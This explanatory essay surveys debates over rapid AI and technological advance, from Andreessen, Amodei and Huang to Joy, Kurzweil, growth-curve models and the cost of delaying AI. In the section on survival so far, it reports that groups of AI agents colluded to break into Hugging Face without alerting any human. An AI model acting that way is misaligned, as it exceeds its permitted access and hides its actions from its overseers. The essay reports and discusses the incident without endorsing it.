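# Optimists, alarmists and believers in a historical rupture: three views of rapid technological advance

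## The three camps and the two questions that separate them

People have argued about where rapid technological advance is leading since at least the time of the steam engine, and in the 2020s most of these arguments concern artificial intelligence (AI). Commentators tend to sort the participants into three camps. Optimists expect rapid advance to be good for people on the whole. Alarmists see it as a major danger. Their opponents use the word as a reproach, but it fits the position whether or not the alarm is justified. The third camp expects a rupture, a change so fast and deep that nobody could understand life afterwards as a continuation of life before.

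Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist who published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023, is a prominent optimist. He thinks AI will make people richer, healthier and better educated, and that holding it back is the greater risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, is probably the best-known alarmist. He thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would very probably kill everyone, because nobody knows how to make one pursue what people want. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, believes in a historical rupture. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045 and calls that event the singularity.

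This sorting has no single author, and newspapers were still publishing maps of the AI factions in September 2026. Its flaw is that it mixes two separate questions. Optimists and alarmists disagree about whether the change will be good, while believers in a rupture hold a view about how large and sudden it will be. One person can therefore belong to two camps. Kurzweil expects a rupture and looks forward to it, and Yudkowsky expects an equally sharp break but thinks nobody would survive it.

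### Size and value

The three camps also leave out people who doubt that any rupture is coming. Gradualists expect AI to change society over decades, at the pace of earlier major technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made that case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk at Harvard, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan believes that the effects of advanced AI, "even if transformative, will unfold slowly". He distinguishes between AI methods, applications and adoption. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around a method that a laboratory found in months.

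With the gradualists included, the two questions give a grid of four cells.

| | Expects the effect to be good | Expects grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects a rupture** | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
| **Expects no rupture** | Andreessen; Narayanan and Kapoor, nearer the middle | None of these five |

Two of the placements need a caveat. Andreessen ranks AI with electricity and the microchip, and probably above them, so he expects a large effect. But his argument would hold without a rupture if AI made doctors, teachers and engineers steadily more productive for thirty years, so he is in the lower row. A reader who took his most exuberant writing literally could move him up. Narayanan and Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian pictures, and they are near the middle because they think the balance of good and harm depends on what people and institutions do with the technology.

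The phrase "even if transformative" also shows that the vertical axis combines the size of a change with its speed. A change can be both enormous and slow, as the Industrial Revolution was.

A single scale from hope to fear can group together people with opposite worries. The sociologist Ullica Segerstrale, in *Futuristic Scenarios and Human Nature*, counts the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen among the technological pessimists because they suspect that the great inventions are behind us and that growth may stall. She then turns to the fears of Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who could not see how humanity would avoid mass destruction. Solid evidence of a slowdown in technology would make Gordon more pessimistic, since he worries that too little will happen, but it would reassure Joy, who fears that far too much will.

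### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini (2025), political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that we have to ask how much AI will change society before we ask whether the change will be good or bad. They divide people into "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, never arrives or changes little, nobody needs to ask whether it will bring paradise or extinction.

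They complain that public debate usually skips this step. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a warning about extinction from AI signed by many prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, repeated the warning as a call from scientists and experts, and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. His account left out the experts who doubted that AGI would transform anything.

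Fisher and Severini then split each camp by how certain its members are. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that the singularity had to come, even though nobody could yet predict how. This is strong transformationalism, which Kurzweil shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds the weak form because his view depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible, both of which he thinks are likely but not guaranteed. Among the skeptics, the forecaster Theodore Modis counts as weak because he accepts long-range prediction but fits different curves to the data. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, counted as strong because she distrusted such long-range thinking altogether. The economist Daron Acemoglu has a similar view. He declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead and told readers not to believe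 the "AI hype". He has also argued that human misuse of AI is a more immediate risk than superintelligence, so he comes close to fitting the empty cell of the grid.

Fisher and Severini trace the split to three disagreements that technical knowledge of present systems can't settle. People disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it there, about how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and about the path that technology follows over the long run. In their simple model of that path, innovations push technology forward, and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems on which other advances depend, hold it back. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, it stays roughly steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the outcome is a singularity of the kind Kurzweil expects.

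Fisher and Severini conclude that none of these disagreements is open to scientific proof. That conclusion goes too far for the disagreement about the path of technology. Economists estimate how much research effort an advance requires and whether that amount is rising, and Fisher and Severini cite such estimates themselves. A long enough run of estimates ought to change a reasonable person's expectations, even if it never amounts to proof.

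The priority of size over value also holds mainly for extreme outcomes. Extinction by superintelligence requires a superintelligence, but a gradualist can still worry about fraud, surveillance and lost jobs, which require much less. Timing matters too, because someone who puts the chance of a rupture at one in ten still has to decide what to do about it before anyone knows whether it is coming.

What people believe about AGI can also affect whether it gets built. Vinge argued in 1993 that the rewards of building a superintelligence first would make people stop at nothing to do it. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors already believed it was.

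On the question of value itself, people in the debate often try to explain why someone holds a view. Hinton has attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Andreessen divides the fearful into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Such explanations might account for a person's view, but they have no bearing on whether it is correct.

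### Garreau's Heaven, Hell and Prevail

Joel Garreau, a journalist and editor at the *Washington Post*, had proposed a different three-way division twenty years earlier in *Radical Evolution* (2005). The book covered genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology, especially their use on human bodies and minds. Garreau interviewed the people behind the ideas and gave each main scenario a spokesman. Kurzweil spoke for Heaven, in which technology conquers disease and poverty largely on its own. Joy, who had urged scientists to give up some lines of research in a *Wired* article of April 2000, spoke for Hell, in which the same technologies destroy large parts of humanity or the biosphere. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, spoke for Prevail, in which ordinary people muddle through and choose their future effectively.

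Heaven and Hell match the optimists and the alarmists, but Prevail doesn't match the believers in a rupture. Garreau had already placed Kurzweil in Heaven, and he treated exponential technology as common ground between Heaven and Hell. Prevail differs from both on a further question, whether people or their technology determine the course of history. Garreau's later essay in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, describes Heaven and Hell as "technodeterministic", meaning that they assume our gear shapes history and individuals can do little about it. He insisted that Prevail is "not some middle ground" between them. He granted that technology might follow a smooth exponential curve but denied that human fortunes would follow the same one.

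That puts him near the gradualists, who also see a wide gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it. But his evidence was thin, and he admitted that his confidence rested on faith and a hunch. He pointed to the spread of mobile phones within thirty years, and to eBay, Facebook and YouTube, as possible signs that large numbers of people can solve problems without leaders.

Bostrom found Garreau's scheme imprecise. In *The Future of Humankind*, a 2005 review of the book in Scientific American, he complained that a reader can't tell whether all the scenarios are separate possibilities, since Garreau also described a "Curve" scenario and a "Singularity" scenario, the latter with greater-than-human intelligence before 2030. He added that Hell groups together very different fears, since Joy feared for human survival and Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics,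 feared for human dignity. Garreau's warning signs are also imprecise. One early sign of Heaven was that the phrase "The Singularity" would enter common usage, which has happened but could have happened just as easily under the Hell scenario.

### Adams, von Neumann and the word "singularity"

The idea that technology speeds up towards some limit is much older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured progress by coal. By his rough estimate, the power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A ship of 1905 offered 30,000 horsepower, and halving that seven times, once for each decade, gave 234 horsepower in 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. He thought that another generation of such growth would require "a new social mind", and that every American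 alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

He also left other outcomes open. If the human mind behaved like a vegetable, he wrote, it must reach its limits of growth. A limit was the better guess for steamers, since twelve more doublings would have given a ship of 2025 about 120 million horsepower, and no ship comes close to that.

In 1909 Adams tried to date the change, in an essay that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He supposed that human thought passes through phases, much as ice turns to water and water to steam, and that each phase lasts the square root of the one before it. The mechanical phase had run for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last about seventeen years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another hundred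 years, the end would come around 2025. Adams could imagine either a very long standstill after that or a transformation as surprising as the change of water to vapour.

Fisher and Severini write that Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier, but this combines two separate statements. The straight line describes his curve for the twentieth century as a whole, and 2025 is the later of his two end dates. Neither date deserves much weight, because both depend on taking the square root of a length of time, and the result changes with the unit. A phase of 300 years gives a next phase of about 17 years, but the same phase counted as 3,600 months gives 60 months, or five years.

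The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann, at second hand. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form. Later authors often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's summary and doesn't show which of the two men said what. It doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam also remembered that von Neumann had considered a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely, and had fortunately been wrong.

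Von Neumann's published view was more practical. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) discussed the dangers of technical progress, including the atomic bomb and climate change. The web post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces a central passage. He wrote that technology's effects had become global, so people could no longer absorb further acceleration by spreading their activities over a larger area. The only safeguard he saw was a sequence of "small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. This view is closer to Prevail than to Hell in Garreau's scheme.

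### Three growth curves

Adams's steady doubling, the limited growth he compared to a vegetable's, and the singularity in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann correspond to three different curves. Much of the dispute over a rupture is about which of these curves technology follows. Let *x* be the level of technology on some measure, starting at 1, *t* the time in years, and *k* a constant that sets the speed.

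Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, like compound interest. The rate of change is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, which gives *x* = e^(*kt*). Every doubling takes the same amount of time, and *x* is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the level reached, as it might if better technology also sped up research. The rate of change is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², and the formula is *x* = 1/(1 − *kt*). At *t* = 1/*k* the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call that date a singularity, a point where the function has no definite value.

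Logistic growth, or growth along an S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit *L*. The rate of change is d*x*/d*t* = *kx*(1 − *x*/*L*), and the formula is *x* = *L*/(1 + (*L* − 1)e^(−*kt*)).

With *k* = 0.02 a year and a limit of 10 for the S-curve, the three give these values:

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
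| 25 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.3 |

After ten years the highest value is less than 5 percent above the lowest. Even someone who measured technology to within a few percent, which would be remarkably accurate, could not tell which curve they were on. After 25 years the hyperbola has pulled ahead, but the exponential and the S-curve are still within 7 percent of each other. On the hyperbola there is then very little time to react, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 25 years, the second twelve and a half, and the third just over six. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the formula must stop holding before year 50, but it doesn't show whether growth will then level off or change in some other way.

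The S-curve misleads in the opposite direction. In this example, its yearly gains keep growing until about year 110, when it reaches half its limit. People living through those years could easily mistake the curve for an exponential.

Modis and Kurzweil have argued over this point for years. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns allows for each single technology to level off, replies that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. The limit is hard to predict even when it has a known maximum. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 percent, a figure he offered as notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising. Modis knew that the limit couldn't exceed 100 percent, because he was measuring a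 share of the population. For technology as a whole, nobody knows the value of *L*, or whether there is a limit at all.

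## The optimists: why faster technology is expected to improve life

Optimists argue that technology has made life better for most people so far and that AI will improve it further. This argument doesn't depend on which growth curve technology follows. Optimists disagree about speed. Accelerationists want developers to build AI faster and with little restriction, while conditional optimists expect equally great benefits provided that people manage the risks.

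In September 2026 this disagreement became a public quarrel between two chief executives. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who has written one of the most hopeful essays about AI, called on the industry to slow down to allow time for safeguards. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the industry. Hong (2026) reports in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* that Huang called predictions of catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible" and put the chance of the world ending that year at zero.

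### The accelerationists

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that AI should improve life by giving everyone more intelligence to draw on. Smarter people do better at school and at work, he writes, and they live longer. He also credits human intelligence with the science, medicine and engineering that separate modern life from subsistence farming. He expects AI to improve all of these things further, and imagines a patient tutor for every child and a research partner for every scientist.

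The argument about smarter people is weaker than it looks, because the studies behind it usually compare people who live in the same society at the same time. A clever applicant may get a job because the other applicants are less clever, and that advantage disappears if everyone improves equally. The historical argument doesn't have this problem, since a vaccine works just as well when everybody has it.

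Four months later, Andreessen added a theory of growth in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Economies can grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely, and he thinks everything good depends on growth. He wants cheap energy and cheap intelligence to feed each other until physical goods cost as little as pencils.

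Andreessen also embraces accelerationism by name, as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and wants it to ensure that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes true. Since he wants people to make the law come true, he seems to treat it as a goal rather than a description of how technology behaves anyway. His list of enemies includes the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He blames it for stopping the spread of nuclear power.

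Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) quotes Andreessen conceding one danger, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he thinks a ban would be hopeless, because AI consists of mathematics and code, which are much easier to get than plutonium. His argument holds for small models that run on a laptop, but the most capable systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track far more easily than code.

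Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more radical doctrine that spread on social media in 2022 and 2023. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and worries a great deal about AI. Andreessen puts two of e/acc's leading accounts, @BasedBeffJezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and @bayeslord, at the top of his list of "patron saints". The movement's early posts start from thermodynamics. On this view, life persists by capturing usable energy, and civilisations that capture more of it tend to outgrow the rest. Markets and AI continue this process, so people should help it along.

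Even if the universe favours whatever captures the most energy, the result may not be good for anyone. A bacterial infection, for example, turns available energy into growth very effectively. The early posts also disclaimed any special attachment to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Someone who took that seriously might welcome machines that replaced humanity, and would then no longer be an optimist in the sense of expecting technology to benefit people. Andreessen doesn't go that far, since he insists that the machines work for us.

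Most people who now use the label probably mean something milder. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions, describes effective accelerationists as people who expect better medicine, higher living standards and less dangerous work. It distinguishes them from the "tech right", which wants the same speed but puts more weight on American dominance over China.

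Huang's position is more moderate than his 0% estimate suggests. He wants the industry to go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and he treats safety as an engineering problem that companies should solve under existing law. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026) adds that he opposes shipping products before they are safe. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had said in August that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. His estimate also covers only the period to 2030, so it does not rule out a substantial risk in 2035.

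Huang also argues that talk of doom frightens away the investment that would make AI safer, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem* reported in January 2026. This could happen, but there is little sign of it so far. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world while the warnings were getting louder.

### The conditional optimists

In his hopeful October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains that he talks so much about risks because he sees them as the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. He assumes the arrival of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He then asks what would happen in the following five to ten years.

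Amodei doesn't expect everything to change overnight, because extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, no matter how clever the experimenter is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and laws and habits slow people down. He expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, but not the laws of physics.

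Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. The gene-editing method CRISPR was one. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and that many came later than they could have, which suggests that skill was scarcer than time or equipment. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

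This evidence is suggestive at best, because a researcher with one great success also gets money and good students, which help produce another. Missed opportunities are also much easier to see afterwards.

Some of his forecasts also go further than his own figures support. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year and that reductions of 95 percent or more seem possible. At 2 percent a year, a 95 percent reduction takes about 148 years, since 0.98^148 ≈ 0.05. A century of progress at that rate, compressed into a decade, would reduce death rates by 87 percent. He also expects lifespans to double to around 150, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. As he acknowledges, the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children, and slowing ageing is a different problem.

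Amodei is less confident that the benefits will reach everyone. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 percent a year, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. Growth at that rate would give about $12,400 after ten years, close to China's figure, but only about $5,000 after five. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace and democracy unless people fight for that outcome, because it also makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

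Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has a similar outlook. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. He and Amodei both signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

### The historical record

The long-run data on human welfare are the strongest part of the optimists' case. Our World in Data, a research project based at Oxford, puts global life expectancy at about 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Around 1800, roughly 43 percent of children died before age five, compared with fewer than 4 percent today. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty (defined by the World Bank as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices) fell from about 43 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2025.

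Technology explains only part of the past gains in health and income. Vaccines and fertilisers mattered a great deal, but so did sewers, public health services and economic reform in China, which accounts for a large part of the fall in poverty. More than four million children under five still die every year, many of them from illnesses that doctors have known how to prevent or treat for decades. Those children lack access to a clinic, and a new invention would help them only if it made clinics much cheaper or less necessary.

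Andreessen greatly overstates how much living standards have risen. In his essay on the website of a16z, his investment firm, he credits intelligence with raising them about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Someone who lives on a dollar a day has $365 a year, and 10,000 times that is $3.65 million. Output per person in the United States is about $75,000 a year, or roughly 200 times $365. A 200-fold increase is still astonishing, and it would support his argument just as well.

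Optimists also point to forecasts of mass unemployment that failed. In March 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, which warned that computers and automatic machines would soon break the link between work and income. Unemployment was then a little over 5 percent, and by 1969 it had fallen below 4. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

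Such failures suggest that people underestimate how much work remains once a machine takes over part of a job. They are weaker evidence about a machine that could do the remaining part too. Andreessen's answer to that case is comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's idea that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, because their time is limited. He thinks this guarantees high employment at any level of technology, but it doesn't guarantee high wages. If companies can run unlimited copies of an AI worker for a dollar an hour each, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same work.

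### What AI has already done for health, safety and learning

Driverless cars provide some of the clearest measurements. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel by taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google. The taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, although other people can check crash reports. The study covers too few miles to settle whether the taxis cause fewer deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over the same distance.

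Medicine has at least one large randomised trial of software that helps radiologists read scans. Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported on about 106,000 Swedish women who attended breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. For the other half, software sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent less reading.

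Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives, since some tumours would never have caused harm. A stricter test is to count the cancers that turn up between screenings, many of which the screening missed. In the trial's final results, published in January 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per thousand women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the results show that radiologists could save a lot of time without missing noticeably more cancers.

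How much students learn from AI depends heavily on how they use it. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, gave 194 Harvard physics students an AI tutor for one lesson and a well-run class for another. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave a plain chatbot to secondary-school students in Turkey, who solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly. In an exam without the chatbot, these students did 17 percent worse than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the damage, so Andreessen's infinitely patient tutor would have to withhold some of the answers a child asks for.

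These benefits are real, but they do little to support acceleration in particular. Driverless taxis, mammogram software and AlphaFold are specialised systems, and a pause in training the most capable general models wouldn't take them out of use. To show that slowing the development of the most advanced models would lead to more deaths, accelerationists need evidence that those models will bring cures sooner. For now, they rely mostly on forecasts like Amodei's.

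### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen argues in the manifesto that slowing AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". By the same reasoning, foreseeable deaths from going too fast would also be murder, so the useful question is which course leads to more deaths.

A simple calculation gives a starting point. Let *D* be the number of deaths a year that advanced AI would eventually prevent, and *N* the number of people alive. A one-year delay moves the whole schedule of benefits back by a year. Even if the benefits arrive gradually, the total loss comes to one full year's worth, or *D* lives. Suppose the delay also lowers the probability of human extinction by Δ*p*. That saves Δ*p* × *N* lives on average. The two effects balance when

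Δ*p* = *D*/*N*.

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8.3 billion are alive. If AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.72 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.28 percent. This is an extreme assumption in the optimists' favour. The table also shows the results for smaller benefits, and for counting 100 billion future people as much as those now alive. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in less than 800 years.

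| Deaths a year that AI would prevent | Break-even cut in risk, counting people now alive | Break-even cut, counting 100 billion future people too |
|---|---|---|
| All, 60 million | 0.72 points | 0.055 points |
| Half, 30 million | 0.36 points | 0.028 points |
| 95 percent of cancer deaths, about 9 million | 0.11 points | 0.008 points |
| 85 percent of road deaths, about 1 million | 0.012 points | 0.0009 points |

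Counting years of life changes the result again. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while the average person would lose forty years to extinction, the first figure in the table would fall from 0.72 to 0.18 points. But if AI let everyone live to 150, an eighty-year-old would gain seventy years, and that figure would rise most of the way back to 0.72.

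People of different ages could therefore reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone who is eighty and seriously ill might accept a large risk to humanity in exchange for a cure next year, because they would almost certainly die waiting. A parent thinking of a ten-year-old would want the risk to be much smaller.

Future people affect the result even more than the table suggests, because 100 billion is a low estimate if humanity survives for long. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that on a utilitarian view, which counts everyone's welfare equally whenever they live, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Many people reject that view because they don't think we owe anything to people who may never exist, so for them the left-hand column is the relevant one.

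The calculation still needs an estimate of how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to remove about a fourteenth of the risk if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and almost three-quarters of it if the chance is 1 percent. If the chance is zero, as Huang estimates, no delay could be worthwhile on these grounds. A delay could even increase the danger if it let a less careful developer or government take the lead, which is a large part of why many accelerationists oppose one. Whether deceleration causes more deaths than it prevents therefore depends mainly on how dangerous AI is, and accelerationists and alarmists disagree about that.

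### Survival so far, losers and profits

Optimists often reply that people have feared every important technology, including electric light and the car, and that humanity has survived. Andreessen calls the present fear a moral panic and refers readers to Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. A collection of mistaken warnings can't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong. In his notes on Andreessen's first essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks whether the archive has room for people who correctly predicted bad outcomes.

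Humanity's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people have introduced 100 major technologies and none has caused extinction. If each had carried a 3 percent risk, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. So the record is good evidence against an average risk much above 3 percent per technology, but not against a risk of 1 or 2 percent, and even 1 percent is above the break-even figure of 0.72 points. The calculation also assumes that AI resembles the earlier technologies, which the alarmists deny.

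Andreessen replies that AI does resemble them. He describes it as code that people own and control, with no more wish to kill anyone than a toaster has. He calls the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error, because evolution never shaped computers to fight for survival. But a system can pursue a harmful goal without being alive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that groups of its AI agents had worked together to break into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but a toaster could not have done it. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen calls AI mere code after describing it earlier in the same essay as an infinitely compassionate tutor.

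Some people can also lose while the average rises. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' Pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by about 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 percent. Optimists reply that wages later caught up and that a richer society can afford to compensate those who lose. Both points are fair, but a weaver who was twenty in 1780 probably didn't live to see wages catch up, and compensation happens only if a government decides to pay it. Amodei accepts this more readily than Andreessen, and writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else.

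The optimists have financial interests in AI. According to TIME, Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. Huang's company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. Amodei also runs an AI company, and says he rarely discusses AI's benefits partly to avoid "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments. These interests don't refute their arguments, but a claim like Huang's figure of zero, which he gave without a calculation that anyone could check, deserves little weight on his authority alone.

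Andreessen and Huang answer calls for restrictions by questioning the motives behind them. Andreessen sees big AI companies as opportunists that would welcome rules to keep out smaller competitors, and compares them to the bootleggers who profited from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Huang suspects that the companies asking for regulation really want relief from existing law.

Andreessen's better reply cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their inventions create. The rest goes to other people, largely through lower prices. If that holds for AI, the public stands to gain far more from it than investors do. But a company that receives a small share of the benefits may also bear only a small share of the damage, so its profits are a poor guide to how fast it should develop the technology.

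## The alarmists: why advanced technology is expected to threaten humanity

Whether the benefits of delaying a technology outweigh the harms depends on how dangerous the technology is. Alarmists think some technologies are so dangerous that people should give them up, or at least develop them more slowly. Their best-known argument today is about AI, but in 2000 it was about anything that could copy itself.

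### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, who had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, was not hostile to technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether people would fuse with robots. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers.

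The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most described people leaving more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

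Joy's own argument covers genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which aims to build things molecule by molecule. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a microscopic robot could make copies of itself. In 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. In ten hours it would double 36 times, turning one device into 2^36, or about 69 billion. A real device would soon run short of energy and materials, but copying can do enormous damage before it stops, as it has in epidemics.

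Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities as well as knowledge, so only governments have built them. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would let individuals cause mass destruction. As more people gain that ability, the danger can rise steeply even if no one becomes more malicious. If each person able to make a deadly plague has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one of *N* such people tries is 1 − 0.999999^*N*. That is 0.1 percent a year for a thousand specialists and 63 percent for a million people.

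Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which are hard to invent but easy to copy, and the international convention that followed in 1972. He wanted inspections, an ethical code for scientists and engineers, and people brave enough to report violations. He admitted that inspection would be difficult because companies were developing these technologies for profit and the same research could serve peaceful or hostile ends.

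A worse problem with the model is that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention has no inspection system that could have detected it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepts most of Joy's fears and says he often defended Joy against critics who thought the technologies impossible, but he objects to abandoning whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, is the result of countless separate projects that are making parts smaller. He thinks that if governments banned it, the work would go underground and only terrorists would have the expertise. He would accept narrower bans, such as one on machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Another safeguard would be to require each machine to get its copying instructions from a secure central server.

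Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, went further and claimed that only a totalitarian system could stop these technologies. That may be true of a ban on all nanotechnology, but many democracies forbid cloning human beings. The amount of control a ban requires depends on how many people can break it and how easily they can hide it.

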